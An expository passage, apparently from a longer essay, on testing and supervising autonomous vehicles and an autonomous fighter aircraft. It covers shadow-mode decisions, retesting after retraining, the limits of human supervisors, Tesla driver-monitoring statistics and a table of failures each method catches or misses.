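Hospitals have trained many thousands of doctors, so supervisors have a good idea of which early skills predict later ones. Similarly, a short driving test works because examiners know roughly what a person who drives well for half an hour can do elsewhere. Nobody has this experience with a new black box. Researchers at Virginia Tech are developing a driving test for automated vehicles, and one of the key questions is which scenarios to include (Virginia Tech, *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles*, 2026).

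A good record at reconnaissance is therefore weak evidence of the fighter's ability to attack. Shadow decisions help because they test the riskier skill directly, but only in situations that arise during reconnaissance. For example, an aircraft taking photographs may keep well away from the air defences that an attacking aircraft would have to fly through.

As in live testing, changes to the software can invalidate earlier test evidence. Retraining the fighter to jam better, for example, could make it worse at reconnaissance, and Porter and colleagues warn that an approved skill may then need retesting. Tate and colleagues say engineers have to make the change and then renew the licence. If a machine that keeps learning gets worse, its owners may be able to restore the version they originally fielded.

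Recordings make some of this retesting easy. If the aircraft stored its raw sensor data, testers can run the new software on every recorded situation overnight and see which decisions have changed.

### What a supervisor can catch

Human supervision works best when the machine can wait for approval, because the person who must approve each attack then has time to look at the target, check it against other information and refuse. Porter and colleagues accept supervision as a safeguard only for tasks that people can meaningfully oversee.

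A person watching a self-driving car has much less time to step in. *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!* (2019), an article by a veteran engineer, disputes that a human observer can react fast enough to prevent harm. (The article uses "shadow driving" to mean the reverse of shadow mode, so the software drives and a person watches.) At 30 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might take to respond.

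Drivers aren't always watching, either. Tesla's North American data cover 513 million supervised lane changes made by its software. In 2.5 per cent of them, or about 13 million, the car had issued a driver-monitoring warning within the previous seven seconds. Software can also fail to detect conditions that require the driver to take over. Quartz reports that US regulators are examining incidents, including a fatal crash, in which Tesla's software did not adequately alert drivers when visibility was poor.

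Carmakers nevertheless plan to reduce supervision. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that General Motors has sold cars since 2017 that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, and that it plans to let them take their eyes off the road from 2028. Years of hands-free driving are weaker evidence about what will happen when the driver is reading, because they show how well the software works with an attentive driver.

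Supervised use and shadow decisions tend to miss different failures:

| Failure | Supervised use | Shadow decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong target | Caught if the supervisor has time and independent information | Found if reviewers know what the target was |
| Overlooking a threat | Caught only if the supervisor notices it | Found only if another source recorded it |
| Swerving suddenly | Often too fast to stop | Found without harm |
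| Drifting gradually off course | Usually caught | Easily missed |
| Reacting badly to an opponent's reply | May appear, with real consequences | Missed |
| Failing in a situation that never came up | Missed | Missed |

An army can use both methods at once, supervising the machine on the approved task and recording its shadow decisions on the next one. Neither method helps with the last row, and people may widen that gap by choosing where to use the machine. In 2025, highways made up 63 per cent of the miles Tesla's customers supervised, compared with 46 per cent of the miles they drove themselves in cars with modern safety features. A commander will probably also send an unproven aircraft on easier missions, so reviewers could collect hundreds of good decisions about isolated radars and none about a radar beside a hospital.
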